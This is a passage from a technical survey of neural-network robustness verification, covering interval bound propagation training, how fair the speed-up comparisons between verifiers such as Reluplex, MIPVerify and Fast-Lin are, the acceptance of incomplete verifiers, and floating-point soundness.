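Splitting the input region works well with five inputs but loses its advantage with hundreds. To choose a cut, BaBSB estimates bounds for two boxes per input, which means 10 boxes on ACAS Xu, 1,568 on MNIST and 6,144 on CIFAR-10. On the image datasets, the chosen cut restricts only one pixel value. Bunel and colleagues describe the existing rules for splitting inputs as either too computationally demanding for problems with many inputs or ineffective on convolutional networks.

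Good bounds became more useful, because a small ε leaves most ReLUs stable. Tjeng and colleagues counted the nodes that MIPVerify's solver explored for 11 combinations of network and ε. In nine, the solver did not have to branch for at least half of the images. On property 1 of ACAS Xu, by contrast, Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per completed network. If bounds settle most queries before the search begins, a method that computes only bounds, such as CROWN or DeepPoly, can answer many of them too.

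However, all the networks in that count had some form of robust training. Anderson and colleagues did not train theirs for verification, and Gurobi with a standard big-M encoding timed out on most queries for their 692-ReLU network. At the same ε, MIPVerify took only seconds per image on a robustly trained network with seven times as many ReLUs. The two programs also compute bounds differently, so training does not account for the whole difference in speed.

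### Training with interval bounds

Interval arithmetic is too loose to prove the property of the two-neuron network without a split. Yet Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used it to train networks with some of the highest verified accuracies of the time. Their method, interval bound propagation (IBP), stores the box of possible values at each layer as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and biases B turns these into

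μ′ = Wμ + B and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU step is the same as in ordinary interval arithmetic. The bounds take about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

IBP avoids one source of looseness by bounding the margin directly. Suppose a hidden neuron h lies between 0 and 4, the right class scores 2h + 1 and a wrong class scores h. Bounding the two scores separately gives a minimum of 1 for the right class and a maximum of 4 for the wrong class, so the lower bound on the margin is −3. But the margin is (2h + 1) − h = h + 1, which is at least 1.

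The training loss combines two cross-entropy losses, one on the network's ordinary scores and one on worst-case scores, where the right class is at its lower bound and every other class is at its upper bound. Training starts with only the ordinary loss and ε at 0, then gradually moves to equal weights and the full ε. Gowal and colleagues found that the gradual increase in ε was necessary. They also got better results by training for larger input changes than they tested, for example with ε = 0.4 for a test at 0.3.

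Training can tighten the intervals because their looseness depends on the weights. If every ReLU is active, interval arithmetic multiplies the radius by |W₂||W₁| over two layers, while the true factor is |W₂W₁|. The two are equal if, for each input and output, the products of the weights along all paths between them have the same sign. Training can therefore tighten the intervals by favoring weights that make paths cancel less.

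Gowal and colleagues checked the result with the mixed-integer encoding from MIPVerify, allowing ten minutes per image. The table gives verified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

| Data | ε | Intervals | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 95.47% | 95.52% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
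| MNIST | 0.4 | 84.99% | 85.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% |

In most rows, the simplest bounds prove robustness at a rate within one percentage point of that of a solver that can search every case. The exception is CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the solver's rate is almost six points higher.

The same solver proved 97.77% of MNIST images robust at ε = 0.1 for the IBP network, but it could not establish a useful bound within the time limit for two networks that had not been trained for verification. One was an ordinary network, which misclassified 27.72% of the images under attack, counting those it already got wrong. The other had been trained on attacks and misclassified only 1.34%, slightly fewer than the IBP network's 2.11%.

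IBP was also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass over the training set took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with Wong and colleagues' method. This speed made it possible to train a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The network classified only 16% of unaltered images correctly, and its verified accuracy at ε = 1/255 was 6.13%. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would achieve 0.1%.

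### DiffAI and CROWN-IBP

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev had already trained networks on bounds from abstract interpretation with DiffAI, published earlier in 2018. Gowal and colleagues attribute their better results to the direct bound on the margin, the gradual training schedule and a different loss. They conclude that training can produce tight verified bounds without a tighter relaxation such as DiffAI's zonotopes.

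CROWN-IBP, which followed in 2019, bounds the hidden neurons with intervals and uses a CROWN-style backward pass only for the final margin. This avoids the part of CROWN that takes the most computation, a separate backward pass for every hidden layer. In the two-neuron network, intervals give the exact range of both pre-activations, and the backward pass then gives y ≥ −4 instead of the interval bound of −8. The tighter bound helps most early in training, when intervals are very loose, so the usual schedule starts with the CROWN-style bound and shifts towards plain intervals.

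### Training for stable ReLUs

Xiao and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples rather than on a bound for the margin, and added changes to make the networks easier to verify exactly. A penalty on large weights and a rule that set weights below 0.001 in magnitude to zero made the weights sparser. Another change removed ReLUs that were almost always in the same phase on the training images.

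They also added a penalty for every unstable ReLU. For bounds l and u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + u·l).

If l is −1 and u is 3, the penalty is about 0.96. If l is 1 and u is 3, it is close to −1. Training can therefore reduce the loss by moving both bounds to the same side of zero. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which can make a stable ReLU look unstable but never make an unstable one look stable, so the penalty applies to every unstable ReLU.

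The experiment below shows how much a network's training affects verification. The networks start from the same design, and MIPVerify checks all of them on MNIST with ε = 0.1. Each row adds one change to those above it. The solving times exclude the time spent computing bounds.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Solving time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
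| On attacks | 95.04% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 |
| Penalty on large weights | 95.25% | 82.17% | 505 | 22 |
| Small weights set to zero | 95.38% | 89.13% | 503 | 12 |
| Rarely switching ReLUs removed | 95.12% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 |
| Penalty on unstable ReLUs | 95.13% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 |

Verified accuracy rose from 19% to 94%, while accuracy under attack barely changed. Xiao and colleagues used the same verifier throughout, so the increase reflects how easy the networks were to verify. The first network even had more time, an hour per image instead of two minutes, although they tested it on only 100 images. Accuracy on unaltered images fell only slightly, from 99.17% to 98.68%.

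On CIFAR-10 the penalty on unstable ReLUs did more harm. At ε = 8/255 it raised verified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under attack from 31.28% to 26.78%. The verifier found enough counterexamples to show that the network trained with the penalty had a true robust accuracy of at most 22.74%. The true robust accuracy of the network trained without it could have been anywhere from 7.09% to 31.28%, so that network may have been the more robust of the two despite its much lower verified accuracy.

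### Verified accuracy across training methods

The table compares single networks. Xiao and colleagues report the DiffAI figures, which cover 500 images and use slightly smaller CIFAR-10 distances than the other rows.

| Training | Verifier | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, as published | Their dual bound | 96.33% | 56.90% | 53.89% | 21.78% |
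| Wong and colleagues, retrained by Gowal and colleagues | Mixed-integer solver | 96.99% | 73.08% | 50.04% | 20.79% |
| ReLU stability | MIPVerify | 94.33% | 80.68% | 45.93% | 20.27% |
| DiffAI | Abstract interpretation | 96.60% | 82.00% | 52.20% | 35.20% |
| IBP | Mixed-integer solver | 97.77% | 91.95% | 50.02% | 32.04% |

Part of the improvement in these figures comes from better verification rather than better training. At ε = 0.3, Wong and Kolter's bound had proved 58.02% of MNIST images robust for one of Wong and colleagues' large networks. MIPVerify raised this to 75.81% without changing the network. At ε = 0.1, Gowal and colleagues report an improvement from 96.33% to 97.77%, but MIPVerify had already proved 97.26% for another of Wong and colleagues' networks. Compared with that figure, the new training method gained about half a percentage point. Better verification alone cannot explain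 its much larger advantage at ε = 0.3.

On CIFAR-10, IBP has no clear lead. Wong and colleagues' published network does better at 2/255, and DiffAI's figure is higher at 8/255. But DiffAI was tested on only 500 images, which gives its figure a standard error of about two percentage points, and at a slightly smaller ε of 7.65/255, so it is unclear which method was better at 8/255. Both methods' guarantees also came with much lower accuracy on unaltered images. DiffAI's network classified 54% of them correctly and the IBP network 49%, compared with 83% for the ordinary network that Gowal and colleagues trained.

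## What the reported speed-ups compared

The training method can change a network's verification time by a factor of thousands, so a speed-up is hard to interpret without knowing which network it was measured on. Speed-ups also depend on the baseline, the computer, the time limit and the problem each tool solves. The table gives these details for seven results from 2017 to 2020.

| Tool | Reported gain | Baseline | Task | ReLUs | Time limit | Hardware | Both complete? |
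|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Networks about ten times larger | Earlier verifiers; the timed test used SMT solvers and Gurobi | 8 ACAS Xu queries | 300 | 4 hours | – | Yes |
| BaBSB | About 100 times faster | Reluplex | 188 ACAS Xu queries | 300 | 2 hours | One core for each tool | Yes |
| MIPVerify | 100 to 1,000 times | Reluplex | Smallest distortion, MNIST | 2 or 3 layers of 20 | None for MIPVerify | 8 virtual processors; Reluplex on another computer | Yes |
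| ReluVal | 200 times on average | Reluplex | 15 ACAS Xu properties | 300 | 24 hours on property 7 | 8 or 16 cores; unclear for Reluplex | Yes |
| Neurify | 20 times on average | ReluVal | The same 15 properties | 300 | – | 8 cores; ReluVal times from the earlier paper | Yes |
| Fast-Lin | More than 10,000 times | Reluplex | Distance to the nearest adversarial example, MNIST | 2 or 3 layers of 20 | – | One core | No |
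| *Fast and Complete* | 4.5 to 44 times | BaBSR | One wrong class per CIFAR-10 image | 3,172 to 6,756 | 1 hour | Graphics processor; BaBSR without one | Yes |

The main result Katz and colleagues reported for Reluplex was the size of the networks, and they claimed no speed-up factor. The speed-up factors for *Fast and Complete* are ratios of its published average times.

### Weak baselines

Reluplex beat Gurobi in a test where Gurobi's ReLU encoding used a very large constant. MIPVerify later gave Gurobi proper neuron bounds and was at least 100 times faster than Reluplex. The two tests used different networks, but they show how much a solver's ranking can depend on who writes its encoding.

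Results also depend on how the query is formulated. Bunel and colleagues tried four mixed-integer variants on the 500 vehicle-collision queries. Three of them used Gurobi to search for any input with a margin of zero or less, and all three produced some false counterexamples because the large constants in the encoding let Gurobi accept a margin of zero that the real network did not produce. The fourth used Gurobi to minimise the margin and stop at a negative value, and it solved all 500 queries correctly. Mixed-integer programming would have looked unreliable if one of the other three had been the baseline.

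The solver library can also change run times by a large factor. In a test in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, MIPVerify took about ten times as long with GLPK as with Gurobi. The free solver Cbc fell between the two, at 19 seconds per image. Reluplex uses a modified version of GLPK, while BaBSB and MIPVerify use Gurobi, so some of their advantage over Reluplex may have come from the library. Programming language probably put BaBSB at a disadvantage, since it is written in Python and Reluplex is written in C++.

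### A bound timed against an exact answer

Fast-Lin's factor of more than 10,000 compares two different tasks. Reluplex found the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, while Fast-Lin found a distance within which there are none. On the two-layer MNIST network, with the runner-up as the wrong class, the averages were 0.0415 for Reluplex and 0.0191 for Fast-Lin. For an image with exactly these values, the two tools would answer robustness queries as follows:

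| ε | Reluplex | Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Robust | Robust |
| 0.03 | Robust | No answer |
| 0.05 | Counterexample | No answer |

A speed factor is meaningful only for the first row, and it would probably be much smaller than the published one. To find the exact distance, Reluplex has to settle queries just above and just below that distance, which tend to be the hardest. Bunel and colleagues varied the margin by which a property was true or false on small digit networks, and found that small margins made queries significantly harder.

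Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some queries unanswered. Its user can raise the limit to get more answers, but extra time does not change Fast-Lin's result.

Weng and colleagues also compared Fast-Lin with linear programming on the triangle relaxation. This comparison is fairer because both methods are incomplete and return a certified distance.

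### Processor cores

Eight cores can make a calculation at most about eight times faster. If Reluplex ran on one core and ReluVal on eight, ReluVal's average speed-up falls from 200 times to 25 times when measured in processor time. Its speed-up in total time over all the properties falls from at least 8.5 times to at least about 1. MIPVerify ran on eight virtual processors, so its speed-ups of 100 to 1,000 times could fall to between about 12 and 125 times.

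Elapsed time matters to someone waiting for an answer, and methods that can use many cores, such as ReluVal, have an advantage by that measure. Processor time better measures how much work an algorithm saves. Bunel and colleagues gave every tool one core, so their speed-up factor is the easiest to interpret in this respect.

### Averages and timeouts

A timeout has no known duration, so researchers have to leave it out of an average or count it as the time limit. The choice can change the result considerably. In the *Fast and Complete* experiments, each timeout counted as one hour. The hard queries on the Base network show the effect:

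| | BaBSR | *Fast and Complete* | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries timed out | 35.2% | 13.0% | – |
| Average, with timeouts counted as one hour | 2,875 s | 634 s | 4.5 |
| Average over solved queries only | About 2,480 s | About 190 s | 13 |

Nearly three quarters of the new verifier's 634 seconds comes from timeouts. The factor of 4.5 is probably too low, because BaBSR had more timeouts. But the factor of 13 isn't fair either, because it compares averages over different sets of queries.

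A few slow cases can also dominate a total. Property 2 took two thirds of ReluVal's time on ACAS Xu. Without it, ReluVal's speed-up over Reluplex in total time rises from 8.5 to 23 times, and Neurify's speed-up over ReluVal rises from 9 to 22 times. Single images can have the same effect. On an MNIST network trained on attacks, MIPVerify's solver explored an average of 750 nodes per image, but none for at least half of the images and 50,360 for the hardest one. A new tool could therefore be slower than MIPVerify on most of these images and still have a lower average time.

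Bunel and colleagues plotted the share of queries each tool had solved over time instead of using averages. Their reported speed-up of about 100 times compares how long BaBSB and Reluplex took to solve 79% of the queries. It excludes the remaining 21%, which Reluplex did not solve within two hours.

### Running a rival's tool

Developers know their own tool best and usually have less reason to tune a competitor's. Katz and colleagues call their Reluplex implementation a proof of concept. It splits a ReLU after five repairs, a threshold they chose by experiment. A researcher who runs the released program on MNIST with its default settings therefore uses a threshold that may suit other networks better.

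Converting queries to a common format can also put a tool at a disadvantage. Bunel and colleagues turned every property into a single number whose sign gives the answer. For property 3 of ACAS Xu, which requires some other advisory to score lower than "clear of conflict", that number is the largest of four differences. Reluplex did not support maxima, so the converted network needed six extra ReLUs. Katz and colleagues could describe a violation of the same property with four linear inequalities and no extra ReLUs. The handicap was probably small, since the network already had 300 ReLUs.

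Tjeng and colleagues had no code for the other mixed-integer verifiers, so they removed one feature at a time from MIPVerify instead. This isolates the effect of each idea better than comparing two complete programs, but it gives only an estimate of the other verifiers' speed.

### Networks that favour one tool

Bunel and colleagues used three sets of queries, and their new methods did not win on all of them. On ACAS Xu, BaBSB was about 100 times faster than Reluplex, but the results on that set alone would have made the new methods look better than they were. On the collision queries, Reluplex and Planet were extremely fast, while reluBaB, one of the new methods, was much slower than the rest. On 27 queries about small digit networks, no tool solved more than half.

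A slow baseline also restricts the choice of networks. Fast-Lin and MIPVerify can both handle networks with thousands of ReLUs, but their comparisons with Reluplex used layers of 20 ReLUs because Reluplex was too slow on anything much larger. The speed-ups would probably be greater on bigger networks, since Reluplex's times would probably grow faster than theirs, but these experiments cannot show how much greater. *Fast and Complete* used only networks trained for robustness, and which of its Base queries counted as "hard" depended on how long BaBSR took.

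### Liu and colleagues' reimplementations

For their survey, Liu and colleagues reimplemented many verifiers in the programming language Julia. Because the verifiers accept different kinds of input regions and output conditions, they divided them into six groups, so that all the verifiers in a group can solve the same problem. One group contains Planet, Reluplex and ReluVal, and another contains Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip, MIPVerify and an iterative linear-programming method.

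One experiment compared ways of bounding neuron values in two networks, each with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons. The MNIST network had 784 inputs, and the other network had random weights and one input.

| Bounds, from tightest to loosest | Time, MNIST network | Time, random network |
|---|---|---|
| Planet's linear programs | 30 s | 2.3 s |
| Planet's linear programs, starting from zonotope bounds | 22 s | 1.5 s |
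| Zonotopes (labelled AI2) | 8.7 ms | 0.06 ms |
| Wong and Kolter's dual, also used by Fast-Lin | 1.1 ms | 0.25 ms |
| Neurify's linear relaxation | 64 s | 24 ms |
| ReluVal's symbolic intervals | 135 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Interval arithmetic | 0.1 ms | 0.02 ms |

The first two methods gave about the same bounds, and so did the zonotopes and Wong and Kolter's dual. The dual was almost eight times faster than zonotopes on the MNIST network but more than four times slower on the random one, so timing them on only one network would have been misleading. The number of inputs probably explains much of the difference, because a zonotope starts with one noise term for each input.

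In Liu and colleagues' implementations, Neurify's bounds took about 470 times as long to compute as ReluVal's on the MNIST network, although Neurify was the faster verifier on every ACAS Xu property in Wang and colleagues' own experiments. Liu and colleagues suspect that the way they handled the relaxation caused the delay. They say they put readability before speed, and that some of their versions are simpler than the originals and can be slower.

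Some of these simplifications remove the features that made a tool fast. The original Planet checks partial combinations of phases, so it can reject many full combinations at once, but the Julia version checks a combination only after every ReLU has a phase. The Julia version of Reluplex splits a violated ReLU immediately instead of first trying to repair it. The version labelled AI2, however, may be better than the original. Its bounds match those of Wong and Kolter's dual, which are more precise than the original AI2's. DeepZ's bounds would also match them, so Liu and colleagues probably used a formula like DeepZ's.

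The main MNIST experiment had 150 queries, which combined three networks (with two, four and six hidden layers), 25 images and two distances (0.02 and 0.05). Most tools only had to prove that the right digit scored higher than the next digit, which is easier than ruling out all nine wrong digits. The group of tools that included AI2 had to rule out all nine, so Liu and colleagues report its results separately.

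Planet, Reluplex and ReluVal finished no queries within the 2,500-second limit. This is not surprising for ReluVal, since a distance of 0.02 is about five pixel levels, and the original program also failed on most images at three to five levels. The timeouts for Planet and Reluplex may be due more to the simplified versions than to the algorithms.

In another test, on a toy network with four hidden neurons, AI2 took 250 seconds and Fast-Lin took 0.0001 seconds. The original AI2 could analyse a network of about 53,000 neurons within an hour, so the Julia implementation must account for most of the 250 seconds. Writing programs in the same language makes their code easier to compare, but does not ensure that they are equally efficient.

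The MNIST networks came from the piecewise-linear category of VNN-COMP 2020, the first of the yearly verification competitions. Shared benchmarks make it harder for developers to choose queries that suit a new tool, but they do not by themselves equalise hardware or tuning effort.

### Differences that survive these objections

There is good evidence that BaBSB outperforms Reluplex on ACAS Xu, since both tools are complete and ran on one core with the same time limit. Even if Gurobi accounts for a tenfold speed-up, as it did in MIPVerify, BaBSB would still be about ten times faster, and it solved 36 more queries. This advantage does not extend to the collision queries, where Reluplex was already fast.

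MIPVerify's advantage is less certain at the lower end of the reported range of 100 to 1,000 times. Eight processors and a better solver library could together account for a factor of about 80, which is nearly all of a 100-fold speed-up but far short of a 1,000-fold one.

ReluVal's average speed-up of 200 times is not very informative, since extra cores could explain its gains on some properties, though not the largest ones. Neurify was faster than ReluVal on all ten original properties, by factors of 1.2 to 32, without having more cores. It was therefore clearly the faster of the two, but its average speed-up of 20 times depends on how one weighs the properties.

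*Fast and Complete* keeps an advantage over BaBSR even on a single processor core. Its advantage over Lagrangian decomposition, which also used a graphics processor, disappears on the Base network.

Fast-Lin's reported factor over Reluplex is not a true speed-up, because Fast-Lin leaves part of the question unanswered. The survey's tests, which used new Julia code, independently support Fast-Lin's speed-up over linear programs. In those tests, Planet's linear programs took about 27,000 times as long as Wong and Kolter's bounds on the MNIST network and 9,000 times as long on the random one. The exact factors depend on the code, but inefficient code is unlikely to explain differences that large.

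## How incomplete verifiers came to be accepted

Fast-Lin cannot decide some queries, however long it runs. This would have excluded it from the 2017 comparison by Bunel and colleagues, who left out over-approximation methods because they can leave a property undecided. They also left out methods that test only a limited set of perturbations, and said that neither kind provides formal guarantees. This is true of the tests, which can miss a counterexample, but too harsh on over-approximation methods. These may fail to find a proof, but any proof they find is guaranteed to be correct.

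Bunel and colleagues used an incomplete bound inside their best verifier, BaBSB. They chose where to cut the input box with Wong and Kolter's dual bound, which they describe as quite loose but very fast. A loose estimate can lead to a poor cut, which wastes time, but it cannot cause a wrong answer because BaBSB computes a separate bound before it discards a box.

The researchers who built incomplete verifiers accepted that their tools would sometimes give no answer. Gehr and colleagues state that abstract interpretation "may fail to prove the property when it holds" and describe their choice of shapes as a tradeoff between precision and speed. Singh and colleagues justify DeepPoly partly by noting that Reluplex, though precise, can handle only very small networks.

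Weng and colleagues wanted a certified bound, meaning one never larger than the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. It also had to be above zero, reasonably close to the true distance and reasonably fast to compute. CLEVER, an earlier robustness score by Weng and others, was more accurate. It came close to Reluplex's exact distances and worked on large ImageNet networks. But CLEVER is only an estimate, and if it is too high, an adversarial example can lie within that distance. Better attacks had already defeated many supposed defences, so Weng and colleagues had good reason to prefer a guaranteed bound, even a loose one, to a more accurate estimate.

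### The precedent in program analysis

The group behind AI2 and DeepPoly used methods from a field that had accepted incompleteness decades earlier. Urban and Miné trace this to Rice's theorem, which implies that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. Every verification tool must therefore give up full automation, generality or completeness. Urban and Miné require all formal methods to be sound but do not require them to be complete.

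Urban and Miné's main example is aircraft software. Astrée, an analyser based on abstract interpretation, checks C programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors. It can raise false alarms, though very few, and engineers must check these by other means. They conclude from the tools the aviation industry uses that safety-critical software needs verification methods that are automatic and sound, including for floating-point arithmetic.

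The precedent applies only partly to neural networks. Rice's theorem concerns programs in general, whereas a query about a ReLU network is decidable because a verifier can check every phase pattern. Incompleteness saves time for these verifiers but is not logically necessary. False alarms are also harder to investigate. An engineer can read the line of code that Astrée flags, but a failed robustness proof does not identify a part of the network that a person could inspect similarly.

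### What a failed proof leaves open

An attack can settle some of the queries that an incomplete verifier cannot. Take the modified two-neuron network, where b = ReLU(x1 − x2). The triangle relaxation proves only that y is at least −6, while the input (2, 0) gives the true minimum, −4. Suppose an attack finds this input:

| Property | Triangle relaxation | Attack | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
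| y > −7 | Proved | No counterexample | True |
| y > −5 | No proof | No counterexample | True |
| y > −3 | No proof | Counterexample | False |

Both methods leave the second property undecided, along with y > t for every other t from −6 to just below −4, even though all of these properties are true.

Running an attack and an incomplete verifier on a set of test images measures the share they leave undecided, which can be much larger than the share proved robust. In the experiment by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues on a nine-layer MNIST network, DeepPoly proved 259 images robust. The attack failed on another 652 that DeepPoly could not prove robust. OptC2V proved at least 269 of those 652 robust.

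The charts in the AI2 and DeepPoly papers give the share of properties proved but not how often an attack succeeds, so readers cannot tell from them how many properties are undecided. Gehr and colleagues explain the fall in AI2's proved share at larger δ by noting that larger regions are more likely to contain adversarial examples, but this accounts for only part of the fall. On the nine-layer MNIST network, boxes proved nothing at any δ above 0.005, while zonotopes proved at least half of the properties at every δ tested, so many of the boxes' failures were due to loose bounds.

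DeepZ shows the same problem at a larger ε. On the small DiffAI-trained MNIST network, it proved slightly more properties than DeepPoly up to ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.12 it proved only 53% while DeepPoly proved 70%. DeepZ therefore failed to prove at least 17% of the properties even though they were true, and a reader who saw only its result could have mistaken these failures for weaknesses in the network.

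Depth also makes the bounds looser. In the CROWN experiments, the gap between the certified distance and the attack distance was much wider for deep CIFAR-10 networks than for a two-layer MNIST network, though the different data sets may explain part of this.

### Timeouts and training

Complete verifiers also leave queries undecided in practice, as Reluplex did with 39 of the 188 ACAS Xu queries in Bunel and colleagues' comparison.

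A user can give a complete verifier such as Reluplex more time and may then get a proof or a counterexample, but the wait can be long. On AI2's larger MNIST networks, Reluplex often needed more than a day for properties that AI2 had proved in minutes. AI2 was therefore more useful for proving properties of networks that size, even though it was incomplete.

Fast bounds were also useful in training, and Singh and colleagues suggested adding DeepPoly's rules to DiffAI for this purpose. This is a strong reason to compute such bounds but a weaker reason to rely on them to verify the trained network. Xiao and colleagues, for example, trained networks with interval bounds but verified them with MIPVerify, which is complete. Training also does not help someone who must verify an existing network without changing it.

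### What the Reluplex researchers built next

In 2018, Kuper and colleagues, including several of Reluplex's developers, still planned to make SMT solving faster. They aimed to verify networks with thousands of neurons or more, and proposed both SMT solvers specialised for neural networks and networks designed to be easier to verify, for example through smaller size, pruned weights or low-precision arithmetic. They did not propose an incomplete verifier, but their report is only three pages long, so the omission is weak evidence that they opposed one.

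They had also found that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier for their solver than networks with a few wide ones. Bound propagation, however, works less well on deeper networks, so advice on designing a verifiable network depended on which kind of verifier its developers planned to use.

The following year, *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, 2019), which Guy Katz co-wrote, brought over-approximation into this line of research by using it to make a network smaller before verification. The smaller network over-approximates the original, so any property proved for it also holds for the original. A counterexample for the smaller network may not be one for the original, so the verifier has to check it there, as in the method by Pulina and Tacchella that Bunel and colleagues had excluded.

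Katz and others released Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in 2019. It kept Reluplex's search through ReLU phases, and its developers later added bounds like DeepPoly's. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) list Marabou with α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, PyRAT and several other verifiers, and say they all use some form of abstract interpretation. Some use it alone as an incomplete method, while others use it to bound the subproblems of a search.

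These two uses require different degrees of acceptance. A bound that is too loose to settle a query leaves it undecided when used alone, but inside a complete search the verifier splits the problem and tries again, so a loose bound only makes the search slower. Marabou's adoption of DeepPoly-style bounds is strong evidence that researchers who favoured complete methods accepted such bounds within a complete search, but it does not show that they accepted incomplete verifiers as replacements for complete ones.

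LeCates and Wu introduce Luna, a bound propagator that other verifiers can use as a component. It implements interval arithmetic, CROWN and CROWN with optimised slopes. Existing programs for optimised slopes were in Python, which made them awkward to call from verifiers written in C++ or MATLAB, so LeCates and Wu wrote Luna in C++. Wu is also one of Marabou's developers.

Luna first uses interval arithmetic to find the unstable neurons, then tightens their bounds by backward substitution. When it optimises slopes, it keeps separate ones for the upper and lower bounds. LeCates and Wu report that, on the 2025 verification competition problems Luna supports, its bounds are comparable to or tighter than those of auto_LiRPA and its overall running time is lower. Nine years after the first Reluplex paper, a researcher from the same line of work was improving the kind of bound that Bunel and colleagues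 had considered insufficient on its own.

### Baselines and the word "verified"

The baselines in new papers also show how attitudes changed. In 2018, the AI2 paper compared its method with Reluplex, and the Fast-Lin paper used Reluplex to find the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. On networks small enough for Reluplex, these comparisons showed how much precision the faster methods lost.

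A year later, Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with three other incomplete verifiers, AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ, which they chose as the leading systems that could handle larger networks. The choice was reasonable, because Reluplex would have timed out on most queries. But the results show only that DeepPoly is usually more precise than other incomplete tools, not how close it comes to the right answer. Other researchers still used complete methods as a check. Gowal and colleagues used a mixed-integer solver to test their interval bounds, and Salman and colleagues used one to test linear relaxations.

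The vocabulary changed less consistently. Weng and colleagues used "certified" for a guaranteed lower bound and "formal verification" for solvers that find the exact distance. The ETH group did not make this distinction. The AI2 paper has "certification" in its title and "verified robustness" on its charts, and the DeepPoly paper uses "certified robustness" and "verified robustness" for the same kind of result. The abstract of the DeepZ paper by Singh and colleagues describes a tool for "certifying" robustness that achieves a "verification accuracy" of 97%.

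Neither word therefore shows whether the verifier was complete. This matters most for images not counted as verified, which may be vulnerable or merely undecided. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2021), which presents a faster version of DeepPoly, avoids the ambiguity by calling its two possible results "Robust" and "Possibly non-robust".

### Rounding errors and soundness

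Some complete verifiers were also less reliable in practice than in theory. Reluplex had safeguards against rounding errors, but Singh and colleagues pointed out that it was still unsound for floating-point arithmetic, as Katz and colleagues had acknowledged. DeepZ and DeepPoly leave more queries undecided but account for rounding in every bound, which can make them a better choice for users who need to trust each proof.

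Incomplete verifiers can have the same problem, and Singh and colleagues criticize Fast-Lin for it. But general solvers add a further risk. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note that SMT and mixed-integer solvers may use heuristics that break soundness. They cite a 2021 study in which Zombori and colleagues misled a verifier by exploiting numerical errors in a mixed-integer solver. Jia and Rinard also used rounding errors to attack verification that year, exploiting differences in numerical precision between the verifier and the deployed network.

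Szász and colleagues state that sound bound-propagation methods, among which they include CROWN, do not have the solver problem and correctly bound the network's exact real-number output. However, LeCates and Wu note that Luna, like other leading tools, computes its bounds in floating-point arithmetic, so its guarantees hold only if rounding errors are ignored. Not all bound propagators therefore share the advantage that DeepZ and DeepPoly had over Reluplex. Urban and Miné accept guarantees that hold only for real-number arithmetic if the tool's developers state this limitation clearly.

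Even a correct proof about real numbers may not apply to the network that a computer runs. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 1 if the computer subtracts first, but 0 if it adds first, because it cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. Different hardware and software can add the same numbers in different orders, and parallel processors may change the order from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on such details, and all the verifiers they tested failed to bound the deployed networks' outputs correctly. Doing the proof in exact arithmetic would not solve this, since the deployed network would still round its results. The networks were designed to mislead verifiers, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary networks have this problem. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible alternative because its rounding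 error has a known limit.
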